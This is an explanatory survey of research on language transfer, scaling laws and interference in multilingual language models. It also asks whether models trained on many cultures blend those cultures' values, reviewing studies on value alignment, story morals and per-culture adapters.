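To find out which languages help each other, they compared a model trained only on a target language t with one trained half on t and half on a source language s. Let d_mono be the number of tokens that the first model read, 42 billion in the main test, and d_bi the total number that the second needed to reach the same loss on t. The transfer score is

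score(s → t) = −(d_bi − 2 d_mono) / d_mono = 2 − d_bi / d_mono.

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. It trained on as much target-language text as the single-language model did, so the source language neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 means that each source-language token was worth as much as a target-language token. A negative score means that the model needed extra target-language text to make up for the presence of the source language.

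Most of the scores are estimates. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 or 90 directly (the paper gives both figures), using models with 2 billion parameters. They predicted the rest of a 38-by-38 grid from the results of training an existing multilingual model further on one language at a time. In cross-validation, these predictions explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. If these averages are on the same scale as the formula, a target language needed about 12% more of its own text to offset a partner in the same script and about 20% more for one in a different script. Sharing a language family also helped. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese benefited one another, as did Indonesian and Malay, while Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. English was among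 the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13.

Longpre and colleagues think script matters because languages with the same script can also share word pieces. Chang and colleagues had found that similar grammar explained 24.2% of the variation in how much the small languages they studied gained, and that geography and shared vocabulary together added only about two percentage points. Both teams agree that related languages make better partners, but they disagree about why.

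Help between languages is often one-sided. Across all pairs, the correlation between language A's effect on B and B's effect on A was −0.11, which is close to zero. Only close relatives, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, had strongly symmetric scores, although a caption in the paper describes the scores in general that way. Chinese and Farsi affected each other very unequally. A small language could therefore benefit from sharing a model with English even if English does worse as a result, or the reverse.

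Model size changes the scores more than longer training does. Language pairs that helped each other did so slightly more in larger models, and English's harm to Chinese shrank towards zero.

ATLAS itself is a formula for predicting a model's loss on a language. It replaces the amount of training text in the usual formula with an effective amount,

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τᵢ S(Dᵢ) + τ_other S(D_other).

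D_t is the amount of text in the target language, the Dᵢ are the amounts in up to three other languages that often appear with it, and D_other is the amount of all other text. The weights τ measure how much a token in another language contributes to the target, and the function S discounts repeated text. When Longpre and colleagues tested the formula on language mixes it hadn't been fitted to, counting only the target language's text explained 64% of the variation in loss. Adding all other text with one common weight raised this to 66%, and giving the three languages their own weights raised it to 82%. Knowing which languages share the model therefore improves predictions of the target language's loss more than knowing the total amount of text in other languages.

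### The price of adding languages

Longpre and colleagues also estimated what it costs to add languages in general. They trained models on mixes of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of each, and fitted the law

L(K, N, D) = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β.

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is that from too little text. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1, so the law becomes the standard single-language one.

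The two exponents on K, both small, measure competition and transfer between languages separately. The researchers estimated φ, which captures the curse of multilinguality, at 0.11, so quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the loss from too few parameters by 4^0.11, an increase of about 16%. They estimated ψ, which captures transfer, at −0.04, so the same change reduces the loss from too little text by about 5%, provided that each language keeps the same amount of text.

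A developer who adds languages can keep the loss on the existing ones from rising by using a larger model and more text. If the number of languages grows by a factor r, the cheapest way is to multiply the parameters by r^(φ/α) and the tokens per language by r^(ψ/β). Compute, the amount of calculation in training, is proportional to parameters times total tokens. It therefore grows by

r × r^(φ/α) × r^(ψ/β) ≈ r^0.97.

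| Number of languages | Parameters | Tokens per language | Total tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | × 1.4 | × 0.69 | × 2.74 | × 3.8 |
| 16 times as many | × 2.0 | × 0.47 | × 7.5 | × 14.7 |

When a model covers four times as many languages, each language needs almost a third less text because the others make up for it. The model has to be 40% larger, and training it takes about 3.8 times the original compute. Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original compute. By this estimate, sharing one model saves about 4%, so training compute alone gives little reason to prefer either approach.

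The law assumes that developers have equal amounts of text in every language and rarely have to repeat any. But the corpus that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. If Swahili made up as large a share of the training data as English, the model would soon be training on repeated Swahili text, and each repetition would improve it less.

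For such languages, a shared model may be the best available starting point. Longpre and colleagues took a model trained on 420 languages, continued training it on one language, and compared it with a new model trained only on that language. The multilingual model did better at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't know why. Training a new Hindi model on even 144 billion tokens would mean repeating all the Hindi in the corpus about 18 times.

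### Four hundred languages and no harm to English

In October 2025, the same month as ATLAS, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* that they found no significant curse of multilinguality. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40% of the data, and between 25 and 400 other languages shared the rest.

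The researchers divided that remainder in two ways. The natural distribution gives each language a share proportional to its amount of text. Temperature sampling shifts some of that share from languages with more text to languages with less.

| Other languages | English loss, natural | English loss, temperature | English benchmarks, natural | English benchmarks, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
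| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1% | 42.4% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400 left English loss unchanged under the natural distribution but raised it by about 1.2% under temperature sampling. The benchmark scores, which have a margin of error of almost two points either way, hardly changed with the number of languages.

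English benchmark scores did depend on how the researchers divided the other text. With 25 languages, the two models had almost the same English loss, yet one scored seven points higher on English benchmarks. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from German and French, which get more text under the natural distribution. But that benefit should have lowered the English loss too, and it didn't. A model's loss can evidently stay the same while its answers change, which is a reason for caution about conclusions based on loss alone.

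Performance in the other languages also held steady under the natural distribution. Under temperature sampling, their average loss rose by up to 0.1 as the number of languages grew from 25 to 400. The rise was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues repeated the comparison without reducing the amount of text in the existing languages. They attribute the problem to data quality, since temperature sampling gives more weight to very small languages, whose web text is often noisy. The remaining rise could also come from crowding, because the new languages add both noise and more to learn.

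A separate experiment tested whether English harms other languages. The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens, so that more English meant less of the other languages, the average loss in those languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40% and rose once it made up half or more. When they instead kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, those languages did as well with 60% English (135 billion tokens) as with none.

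English helped small languages about as much as a close relative did. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of Slavic languages plus a large amount of English, Russian or both. English and Russian worked equally well until they made up more than half of the text, after which Russian was slightly better. Using both worked best. Introducing the languages in stages made no lasting difference. Models that started with English alone reached the same loss in other languages as models trained on all the languages from the beginning.

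### What each experiment held fixed

Longpre and colleagues measured a "curse of multilinguality" and Foroutan and colleagues reported hardly any, but they changed different things when they added languages. The experiments are easier to compare if we look at what happened to the training text in the language being tested.

| Experiment | Largest model | Text in the tested language | Effect of adding other text |
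|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, large languages | 45 million | Unchanged | Like losing 63% to 88% of its text |
| Longpre and colleagues, fixed total split evenly | 8 billion | Shrinks with every new language | Loss rises steadily, less in larger models |
| Foroutan and colleagues, English | 3 billion | Unchanged | None, or a 1.2% rise in loss |
| Foroutan and colleagues, English added on top | 3 billion | Unchanged | None up to 60% English |
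| Foroutan and colleagues, English replaces other text | 3 billion | Shrinks | Loss rises once English reaches half |

When the amount of training text in a language stays the same, adding other languages does serious harm only in the tiny models. In models with billions of parameters, most of the damage comes from other languages' text replacing some of that language's own. In one of Longpre and colleagues' comparisons, a single-language model was trained on 25 billion tokens of its language, while a 50-language model was trained on half a billion tokens of each, so the second model would be expected to do worse.

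The number of languages also means different things in the two studies. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share of the training data. Under a natural distribution, the four-hundredth language contributes so little text that adding it barely changes the training data.

The remaining difference is small enough that the results could both be right. The exponents from ATLAS, combined with its separate fits for English, suggest roughly how much the English loss of a model like Foroutan and colleagues' would rise in going from 25 to 400 equally represented languages. The estimate is 0.2% to 1.8%, depending on the fit, and the observed rise of 1.2% under temperature sampling falls in that range. This agreement is weak evidence, because the estimate extends the law well beyond the 50 languages it is based on and temperature sampling only partly evens out the languages' shares.

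None of this guarantees that small languages do well. Foroutan and colleagues report weighted averages over groups of languages, which can stay flat while a few small languages get worse. A language with a thousandth of the text can also do badly without any interference from other languages, because the model has seen so little of it.

### How much room a language needs

A theorem in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a shared model need not run out of room for more languages. The paper examines how many dimensions a model's internal representations need to hold the same concepts in L languages.

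They required three things of a good multilingual space. Within each language, concepts must have the same order of similarity as in a reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in the reference space, the same must be true of the German words. A concept must also be closer to its translations than to any other concept in any language. Finally, no two words may be so close that the model can't tell them apart.

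Their proof builds such a space. It takes a concept's position z_c, a list of length 1 in the geometric sense, and attaches a short label u_ℓ for the language, of length r:

x = (z_c, u_ℓ) / √(1 + r²).

Two concepts in the same language have the same label, so their similarity is

(cos(z_c, z_c′) + r²) / (1 + r²).

Within each language, the similarity between two concepts rises and falls with their similarity in the reference space, so the order of similarity is the same in every language. To keep translations close, the language labels must point in similar directions. If no two concepts in the reference space have a similarity above γ, a cosine above 1 − (1 − γ)/r² between every two labels is enough. The labels must also differ by some minimum angle so that the model can distinguish the languages.

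A shared model can fit many language labels because the number of directions that are at least a fixed angle apart grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of languages, L, therefore adds only a constant number of dimensions, and the total grows with log L. Bafna and colleagues also prove that no arrangement could make it grow more slowly. They calculate that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world. Large models have thousands of dimensions.

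The theorem shows that a suitable space exists, but not that training will find it. It also covers only the geometry of representations, and a model needs parameters for much else, such as each language's words and grammar. Its most restrictive assumption is that all languages share one set of concepts with the same relations between them. If "duty" were closer to "family" in one language and closer to "law" in another, a single reference space could not serve both, and representing the difference would take extra room. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that concepts specific to a language would also take extra room.

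They also trained small models on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of conditions, varying the total amount of text, how they divided it, and whether they tested all languages or a fixed ten. The representations got consistently worse in four of the eight. In the other four, the tested languages had generally kept plenty of text, which fits the displacement explanation.

Some existing multilingual models still perform worse than single-language models. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, tested whether models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the distance between a model's two representations of the word with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. In both English and Spanish, multilingual models matched the ratings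 less well than single-language models, even after the researchers accounted for model size. The multilingual models' representations explained 16 percentage points less of the variation in the ratings.

The multilingual models split more words into pieces, and their representations pointed in a narrower range of directions. In Spanish, they also attended less to the word that settles the meaning. Once Trott and Rivière included all three factors in their analysis, knowing whether a model was multilingual did not further help predict its performance. Puzzlingly, though, more attention to the word that settles the meaning went with worse performance in that analysis. The study is also correlational, and it covers 24 older models, only four of them multilingual.

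The splitting of words suggests a shortage of vocabulary entries, which has little to do with the number of parameters. A vocabulary has a fixed number of entries, and when a language gets few of them, its words are split into fragments. Conneau and colleagues had already found that enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries raised the accuracy of their 100-language model by 2.8%, even though they shrank the rest of the model to keep its total size the same. Longpre and colleagues found that a multilingual vocabulary made training less efficient even for models trained on only one language. Part of what looks like competition between languages may therefore begin before training, when developers decide which words get their own entries.

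## Do findings about languages carry over to values?

In models with billions of parameters, adding text in other languages did little harm to performance in a language when the amount of its own text stayed the same. If values behaved the same way, a developer could add text from hundreds of cultures and even small ones would keep their norms, as long as the developer didn't cut the amount of text from each. But values differ from languages in important ways, so the finding may not carry over.

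### Telling communities apart

A model can usually identify a text's language within a few words, from the script and vocabulary. In the formula for mixed text, P(g | s), the probability that group g wrote the context s, is then close to 1 for one language. But people who disagree about a norm often write in the same language and use the same words. Either of the two invented communities that disagreed about living with one's parents could begin a sentence with "Until they marry, adult children should". After those words, P(g | s) may still be close to each community's share of the text, so even an ideal model would predict a blend.

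Separate vocabularies also keep apart much of what a model learns. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, planted 2,048 invented facts in training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions in language A and fitted the equation

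accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B count the fact's appearances in each language. The ratio β_B / β_A is the value of reading a fact in the other language, relative to reading it in the language of the question. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic. About 110 readings in one language therefore helped as much as a single reading in the other. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and it reached 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding the second language still made the models slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so a model can become more fluent thanks to another language while learning almost none of its facts.

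To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. The second copy used a different token for every word piece, so the copies had the same grammar and meanings but no tokens in common. Reading a fact in one copy did not help the model learn it in the other. When the researchers made each pair of matching tokens share half of the numbers that represent them inside the model, reading a fact in the other copy became 82.7% as useful as reading it in the same copy.

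Real languages are not quite so isolated. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that many facts crossed between languages early in pretraining, helped by shared scripts and vocabulary. Ukrainian, for example, closely followed Russian. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed all Persian text about certain entities from a model's further training. Using what it had learned in English, the model could still answer some Persian questions about those entities, but not most.

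Two communities that write in the same language share all their tokens, so they lack the barrier that different tokens can create between languages. What a model learns about marriage from the larger community's text can affect what it writes for the smaller one. A model that keeps Arabic apart from English may therefore still blend the values of two communities that both write in Arabic.

### Attitudes may cross more easily than facts

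Sharing parameters across languages helps with grammar because the model can reuse in one language what it learned in another. It might reuse attitudes the same way. When Choenni and colleagues trained a model on Bible verses in a single language, its value profiles in all 13 tested languages moved in the same direction.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, found a more direct sign of shared attitudes. They wrote 14,400 dilemmas based on news reports from the *People's Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, and translated them from Chinese into five other languages. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a Chinese social value, such as patriotism, integrity or the rule of law, and another that sacrifices it. For each value, the researchers averaged the model's internal states for the two kinds of action. Writing these averages as μ⁺ and μ⁻, they calculated a direction

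v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state while it answered. Directions calculated from Chinese text raised support for the Chinese values in all five other languages.

The model therefore seems to represent something about these choices in the same way in every language. But the opposing action usually favours short-term or personal gain, so a direction representing "the more principled choice" would produce the same result as one representing something specifically Chinese.

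If a model shares attitudes across languages, it can get better at a language while losing some of its speakers' values. For example, adding English text might make a model better at predicting Swahili, mostly by improving its grammar, but also make its Swahili answers about family duty more American. Experiments on languages would record only the better predictions and count them as transfer.

### How little norms add to the loss

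Average loss is also a poor measure of whether a norm has survived, because few words depend on the norm. If a language supplies 0.5% of the training text and one in 1,000 of its words expresses a contested norm, those words make up only 5 of every million training words.

In the example of the invented communities, the smaller community supports its norm 80% of the time. A model that predicts the overall blend of 26% has about 0.64 more loss on each relevant word. If it made this error on all the norm-bearing words in the language, its average loss on the language would rise by 0.0006. In Foroutan and colleagues' experiments, English loss varied by 0.004, more than six times as much, between training mixes that they considered equally good for English. A model could therefore get a whole language community's norms wrong without any visible change in a graph of its loss.

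The frequencies are made up, but even if norm-bearing words were five times as common, the rise would be smaller than the variation between those mixes. Over the whole corpus, the original error adds about 0.000003 to the average penalty, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct it before errors in spelling or syntax.

Giving every language an equal share of the training text wouldn't solve this either. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that the text within each language is also unbalanced, since some of its cultures write more than others. Doubling the Portuguese text could add mostly Brazilian views, and doubling the Arabic text could add few views from Sudan.

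### Language skill and cultural alignment

Results from early multilingual models suggested that a model can learn a language without learning its speakers' values. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences in 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or region. They tested three models that had only been pretrained. The models expressed different values in different languages, but these differences only weakly matched those between the countries' survey answers.

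Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models with better language skills also match local values better. They used English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, with three sizes of Google's Gemma and three successive OpenAI models ending with GPT-4o. A model's *cultural alignment* was the correlation, across topics, between the share in favour among its ten imagined respondents and the share in the real survey. The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

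alignment = model's baseline + β₁ × self-consistency + β₂ × language skill,

with a separate β₂ for each model family in each language. Language skill is the model's average score on standard benchmarks. Self-consistency is the correlation between the positions it takes when researchers ask about the same topics again.

For Gemma, better language skills went with better cultural alignment in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, where β₂ was 0.11. The estimates for Portuguese (0.09) and Danish (0.01) were not statistically significant, and the one for Dutch was negative (−0.19). Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill helps until a model can understand the task and knows something about the culture, after which other factors matter more. But with only three models in each family, the regression can't separate language skill from everything else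 that changed between them, including large differences in size among the Gemma models and changes in post-training among OpenAI's.

Self-consistency predicted alignment better than language skill did, with a coefficient of 0.62. Part of this link is arithmetical, because random variation in a model's answers weakens their correlation with anything else. If two rounds of answers correlate at 0.25, even a model whose average positions perfectly matched the survey would score only about 0.5 in a single round. The highest alignment in the study was around 0.4, so some models may match people's values better than their scores suggest.

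The researchers chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country. If models got their values from pretraining text, they should match Danes when answering in Danish, whereas post-training in English should pull them towards Americans. The results fit neither prediction consistently. When answering in Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched local people, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The two predictions are also hard to tell apart, because survey answers from most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95.

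### Knowing about a culture in its own language

*CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for cultural knowledge. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract information from websites about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, covering 140 subjects from units of measurement to family structure. They generated about 44,000 questions from this information, half in English and half in Chinese or Spanish.

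Every model answered questions about Spanish-speaking cultures less accurately in Spanish than in English. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% in English to 76.1% in Spanish, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 80.0% to 56.3%. On questions about Chinese culture, several Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, did better in Chinese, while GPT-4o did about equally well in both languages.

Gaber and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model that has learned about Spanish customs mainly from English text might well struggle to recall them in Spanish. However, the researchers collected the information separately in each language, so the Spanish questions may simply have been harder.

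*CultureScope* concludes that more multilingual training doesn't necessarily improve cultural understanding, citing PolyLM, a model trained on extra multilingual data. Its 13-billion-parameter version scored only 20.4% on the Spanish questions, compared with 74.5% for a similar-sized Qwen model. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in much more than their mix of languages. PolyLM probably also had trouble with the test itself, since it scored only 45.8% in English and its smaller version scored 11.3%, even though some questions were true-or-false. The test also mostly measures knowledge, and a model can describe filial duty accurately without recommending it.

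### Fourteen languages, nearly the same moral

Cultural differences can show more in open-ended writing. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated each summary into all 14 countries' languages. Three people from each language group read each summary and wrote the story's moral, producing 588 morals in total. Seven models did the same task while playing a native speaker from the relevant country.

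The researchers represented the meaning of each moral as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. All the models except two small ones wrote morals for different languages that were more alike than those written by people. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice. The two exceptions also matched human morals poorly, so their variety probably came from worse answers.

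GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also closer to individual people's morals than two people from the same language group were to each other. An average is likewise closer to most members of a group than they are to one another. Wu and Piper suggest that the models approximate the centre of the human answers, perhaps because of averaging across their training data. In a separate survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, but when both choices were human, they slightly favoured those from their own culture.

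The missing variety is less clearly cultural. The morals people wrote had an average similarity of 0.42 across languages and only 0.011 higher within one language, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all the human variety in this study was therefore between individuals. Each model wrote one moral per story and language, so the comparison can't show whether that model's morals would have varied more between cultures than between repeated attempts for the same culture.

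Measuring similarity of meaning can also miss cultural differences. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four models write stories based on proverbs and their translations in up to 15 languages. The lessons mostly stayed the same across languages, but the models changed which characters acted and who held power. Two stories about respecting one's elders could score as nearly identical even if a son makes the decision in one and his grandmother in the other.

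### Do models agree more than people do?

Cultural consensus theory, the method from anthropology that Pothugunta and Lalor applied to models, starts with a table of correlations between every pair of respondents. If a group shares one set of beliefs, a single underlying pattern will explain much of the table. The method measures this as

VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N),

where the λs are the table's eigenvalues, which give the strength of each independent pattern, in descending order. A respondent's *cultural competence* is how closely their answers follow the strongest pattern. The group's consensus answer to a question is an average that gives more weight to people with higher competence.

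The researchers applied this separately to World Values Survey respondents and to ten models, each answering six versions of a prompt that named the country. They covered five countries with low ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, and five with high diversity, such as Malaysia and Peru. The table shows how often the models' consensus answer matched people's, and how much larger or smaller VE was for the models than for people.

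| Topic | Answers matched, low diversity | Difference in VE, low diversity | Answers matched, high diversity | Difference in VE, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 80% | +0.18 | 100% | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88% | +0.12 | 80% | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.15 | 36% | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.31 | 44% | −0.03 |

On religion, the models found the right consensus but exaggerated how much people agree. On science, they agreed with one another, but their answers usually differed from people's. On happiness, they missed a consensus that people in the less diverse countries share. Models can therefore look far more uniform when tested on one topic than on another.

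Because each model gave only its most likely answer to each prompt, these results show agreement between different models, not how much variety any single model contains. But models from several companies agreed with each other more than people did on most topics, so the sameness can't come only from one developer's mix of training languages.

### When the language changes the answer

Results on the Chinese dilemmas appear to contradict the finding that models give similar answers in every language. Xu, Xu and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters how much they supported the action that upheld the Chinese value. Mistral-7B's support was 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian but only 63.6 in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B's support stayed between 87.3 and 91.8 in those three languages and Japanese.

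Mistral's answers changed with the language, but it supported Chinese values least in Chinese, which makes little cultural sense. It was trained mainly on English, so it may have misunderstood some of the Chinese dilemmas. The researchers didn't ask people to choose between the actions, so nobody knows which language's score is closest to its speakers' views.

Models differ in a similar way when asked about Swiss votes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on the same votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with few speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

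In both studies, some of the largest differences between answers in different languages came from models that probably understood one of the languages poorly. If poor understanding caused those differences, improving the models' language skills would make their answers more alike across languages, and the variety lost would have come from errors rather than cultural differences.

### Separating language from country

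A model answering a question in Hindi could be responding to the language itself or to the country it suggests. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tried to separate these effects using ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice to users from ten countries. Some prompts were in the local language, some also included a sentence such as "I am from India", and some included that sentence in an English prompt. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

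The table gives the average ratings for six of the countries and for all nine outside the United States. American users, who wrote in English without naming their country, received advice rated 4.23.

| Country | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
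| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| All nine countries | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

When language was the only clue, eight of the nine averages, all but India's, were between 3.90 and 4.17, close to the American one. Naming the country made the advice more collectivist for China, Mexico, Japan and Nigeria. Once the prompt named the country, its language made little difference on average. The models in Negru and colleagues' study likewise kept mostly the same profile in English and Chinese.

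Language affected the models' advice in different ways, which the average doesn't show. When the prompts in both languages named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4's advice didn't change significantly. These effects are small. Ratings of the advice for Nigerian and American users differed by 0.06 points even when no country was named and the prompts were identical. The rating models were given each user's country, which may explain that gap.

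Jeripity Venkata also concludes that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. The size of these gaps is doubtful because the calculation probably stretched the differences between countries. The study places each country's survey average on the same 1-to-5 scale, and Japan scores exactly 5 on attitudes to divorce and China exactly 1 on authority. If 1 and 5 were the true ends of the survey's scale, as the paper states, everyone in Japan would have had to give the same extreme answer on divorce. The comparison of language with country names doesn't use these figures, so it isn't affected.

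### Why the studies seem to conflict

Some studies tell a model to play a native speaker of a language, while others write to it in that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared these methods using 600 requests for advice, 12 languages besides English and eight models. In one condition, the model read and answered each request in the target language, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, it answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

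When the models played a native speaker, they used warmer wording but gave less concrete advice. They were also more likely to recommend confronting the other person when they had to choose a course of action. For example, when someone asked about a boyfriend who always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 favoured confrontation while playing a Korean speaker in English, but a less direct approach while answering in Korean. Won and Hu didn't compare either method with advice from real speakers, so neither is known to be more accurate.

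This could account for part of the conflict between the results on story morals and those on Chinese dilemmas. Wu and Piper's main test used personas, while Xu, Xu and colleagues changed the language. When Wu and Piper also prompted two models in the original languages, GPT-4o's morals became even more alike across languages and Gemini's became more varied. Both models still varied less than people, so the method doesn't explain all of the sameness. The studies also used different models and tasks. A strong model can sum up every story with a safe generality, while a weak model choosing between two actions may reverse its answer because it misread one word.

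Researchers also disagree about whether answers should change with the language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) treats it as a fault when a model has information about who the user is and still gives different answers in different languages. A Moroccan who writes in Spanish presumably doesn't want to be treated as a Spaniard. But when the language is the only information about the user, it is useful evidence, and a model that doesn't use it will give everyone the same default answer.

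Even when models' answers vary, they may not vary as people's do. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked medical professionals whether models should give consistent answers across languages or adapt them. Among Americans, 57% favoured adapting, compared with 47% of Spaniards and 35% of Germans. Models playing medical professionals from these countries showed no such differences and mostly favoured consistency. Prompting them in English made them favour consistency more and prompting them in German made them favour it less, the reverse of the difference between Americans and Germans.

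### Which parts of the analogy hold

The finding about displaced text should carry over to values. A model learns a community's norms from that community's text, so cutting some of it to make room for other text would leave the model less to learn from. Limited model capacity is probably no greater a problem for values than for languages, since a culture's norms should need less capacity than a whole vocabulary and grammar. Mukherjee and colleagues' larger models also kept local facts apart much better than their smaller ones.

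A model can stay fluent in a language while its answers on family or religion move towards another culture's, so a steady loss on text in that language doesn't show that the model's values have stayed the same. Similarly, adding Spanish text may improve a model's Catalan but also move the values in its Catalan answers towards Spanish ones, so developers can't assume that data from a related language helps with both.

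The rest of the analogy works better for communities that a model can identify from their writing. Almost nobody except Icelanders writes in Icelandic, so a model can learn to associate the language with their views. If a religious minority writes in the majority's language, the model needs some other sign of who is writing. Post-training could still undo what the model learned about Icelanders' views if it teaches the model to give the same answers in every language.

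A direct test would repeat the multilingual experiments but measure values. Researchers would keep the amount of one community's text fixed, add text from communities that disagree with it, and compare the model's answers with those of the first community's members. None of the studies of values described here did this during pretraining.

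## Do cultures need separate parameters or separate models?

If cultures interfere with one another inside a shared model, giving each culture its own parameters should help. Researchers have mostly tested this in fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining. They train a separate adapter or copy of the model for each culture, then compare these with a single version trained on every culture's data.

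The idea of using separate parameters or models comes from work on multilingual language models. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (2022) gave each language its own small module within the model's layers from the start of pretraining, while all languages shared the remaining parameters. The model could cover many languages without losing performance, and developers could add modules for new languages later. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) replaced the single model with several expert models, each trained separately.

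Giving each language its own layers made Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov's models far worse at doing a task in other languages after learning it in English.

### One adapter for ten languages

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, studied whether models favour Western foods, drinks, names and places when a sentence calls for local ones. After "A representative Korean dessert drink", a model should prefer "sikhye", a sweet rice drink, to "espresso". After "Alone at home, drinking", it should favour neither. The researchers scored each ending e after a sentence c by how much the sentence raised its probability:

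s(e | c) = log P(e | c) − log P₀(e),

where P₀(e) is the original model's probability for the ending with no sentence before it. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western ending has the higher s. It should be 0 after a sentence with a cultural cue and 50 after a neutral one.

Researchers trained adapters to meet both targets in Arabic and nine Asian languages, usually with one adapter per language. On Llama-3.1-8B, they also trained a single adapter on all ten languages' data.

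| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Bias score with a cultural cue (ideal 0) | Bias score without one (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| One adapter per language, standard training weights | about 15 | 53.5 |
| One adapter per language, weights adjusted for four languages | 15.2 | 50.3 |
| One adapter for all ten, standard training weights | 17.2 | 56.2 |

The shared adapter kept about 91% of the separate adapters' improvement on sentences with a cultural cue. On neutral sentences, it started 6.6 points below the target for Western endings and ended 6.2 points above it.

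More than half of that overshoot has another cause. Lee and colleagues adjusted the balance between training objectives for four of the separate adapters, and without this adjustment the separate adapters overshot by 3.5 points on average. The remaining 2.7 points could come from interference, as they suggest. But the two averages have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.7, so the difference could also be due to chance.

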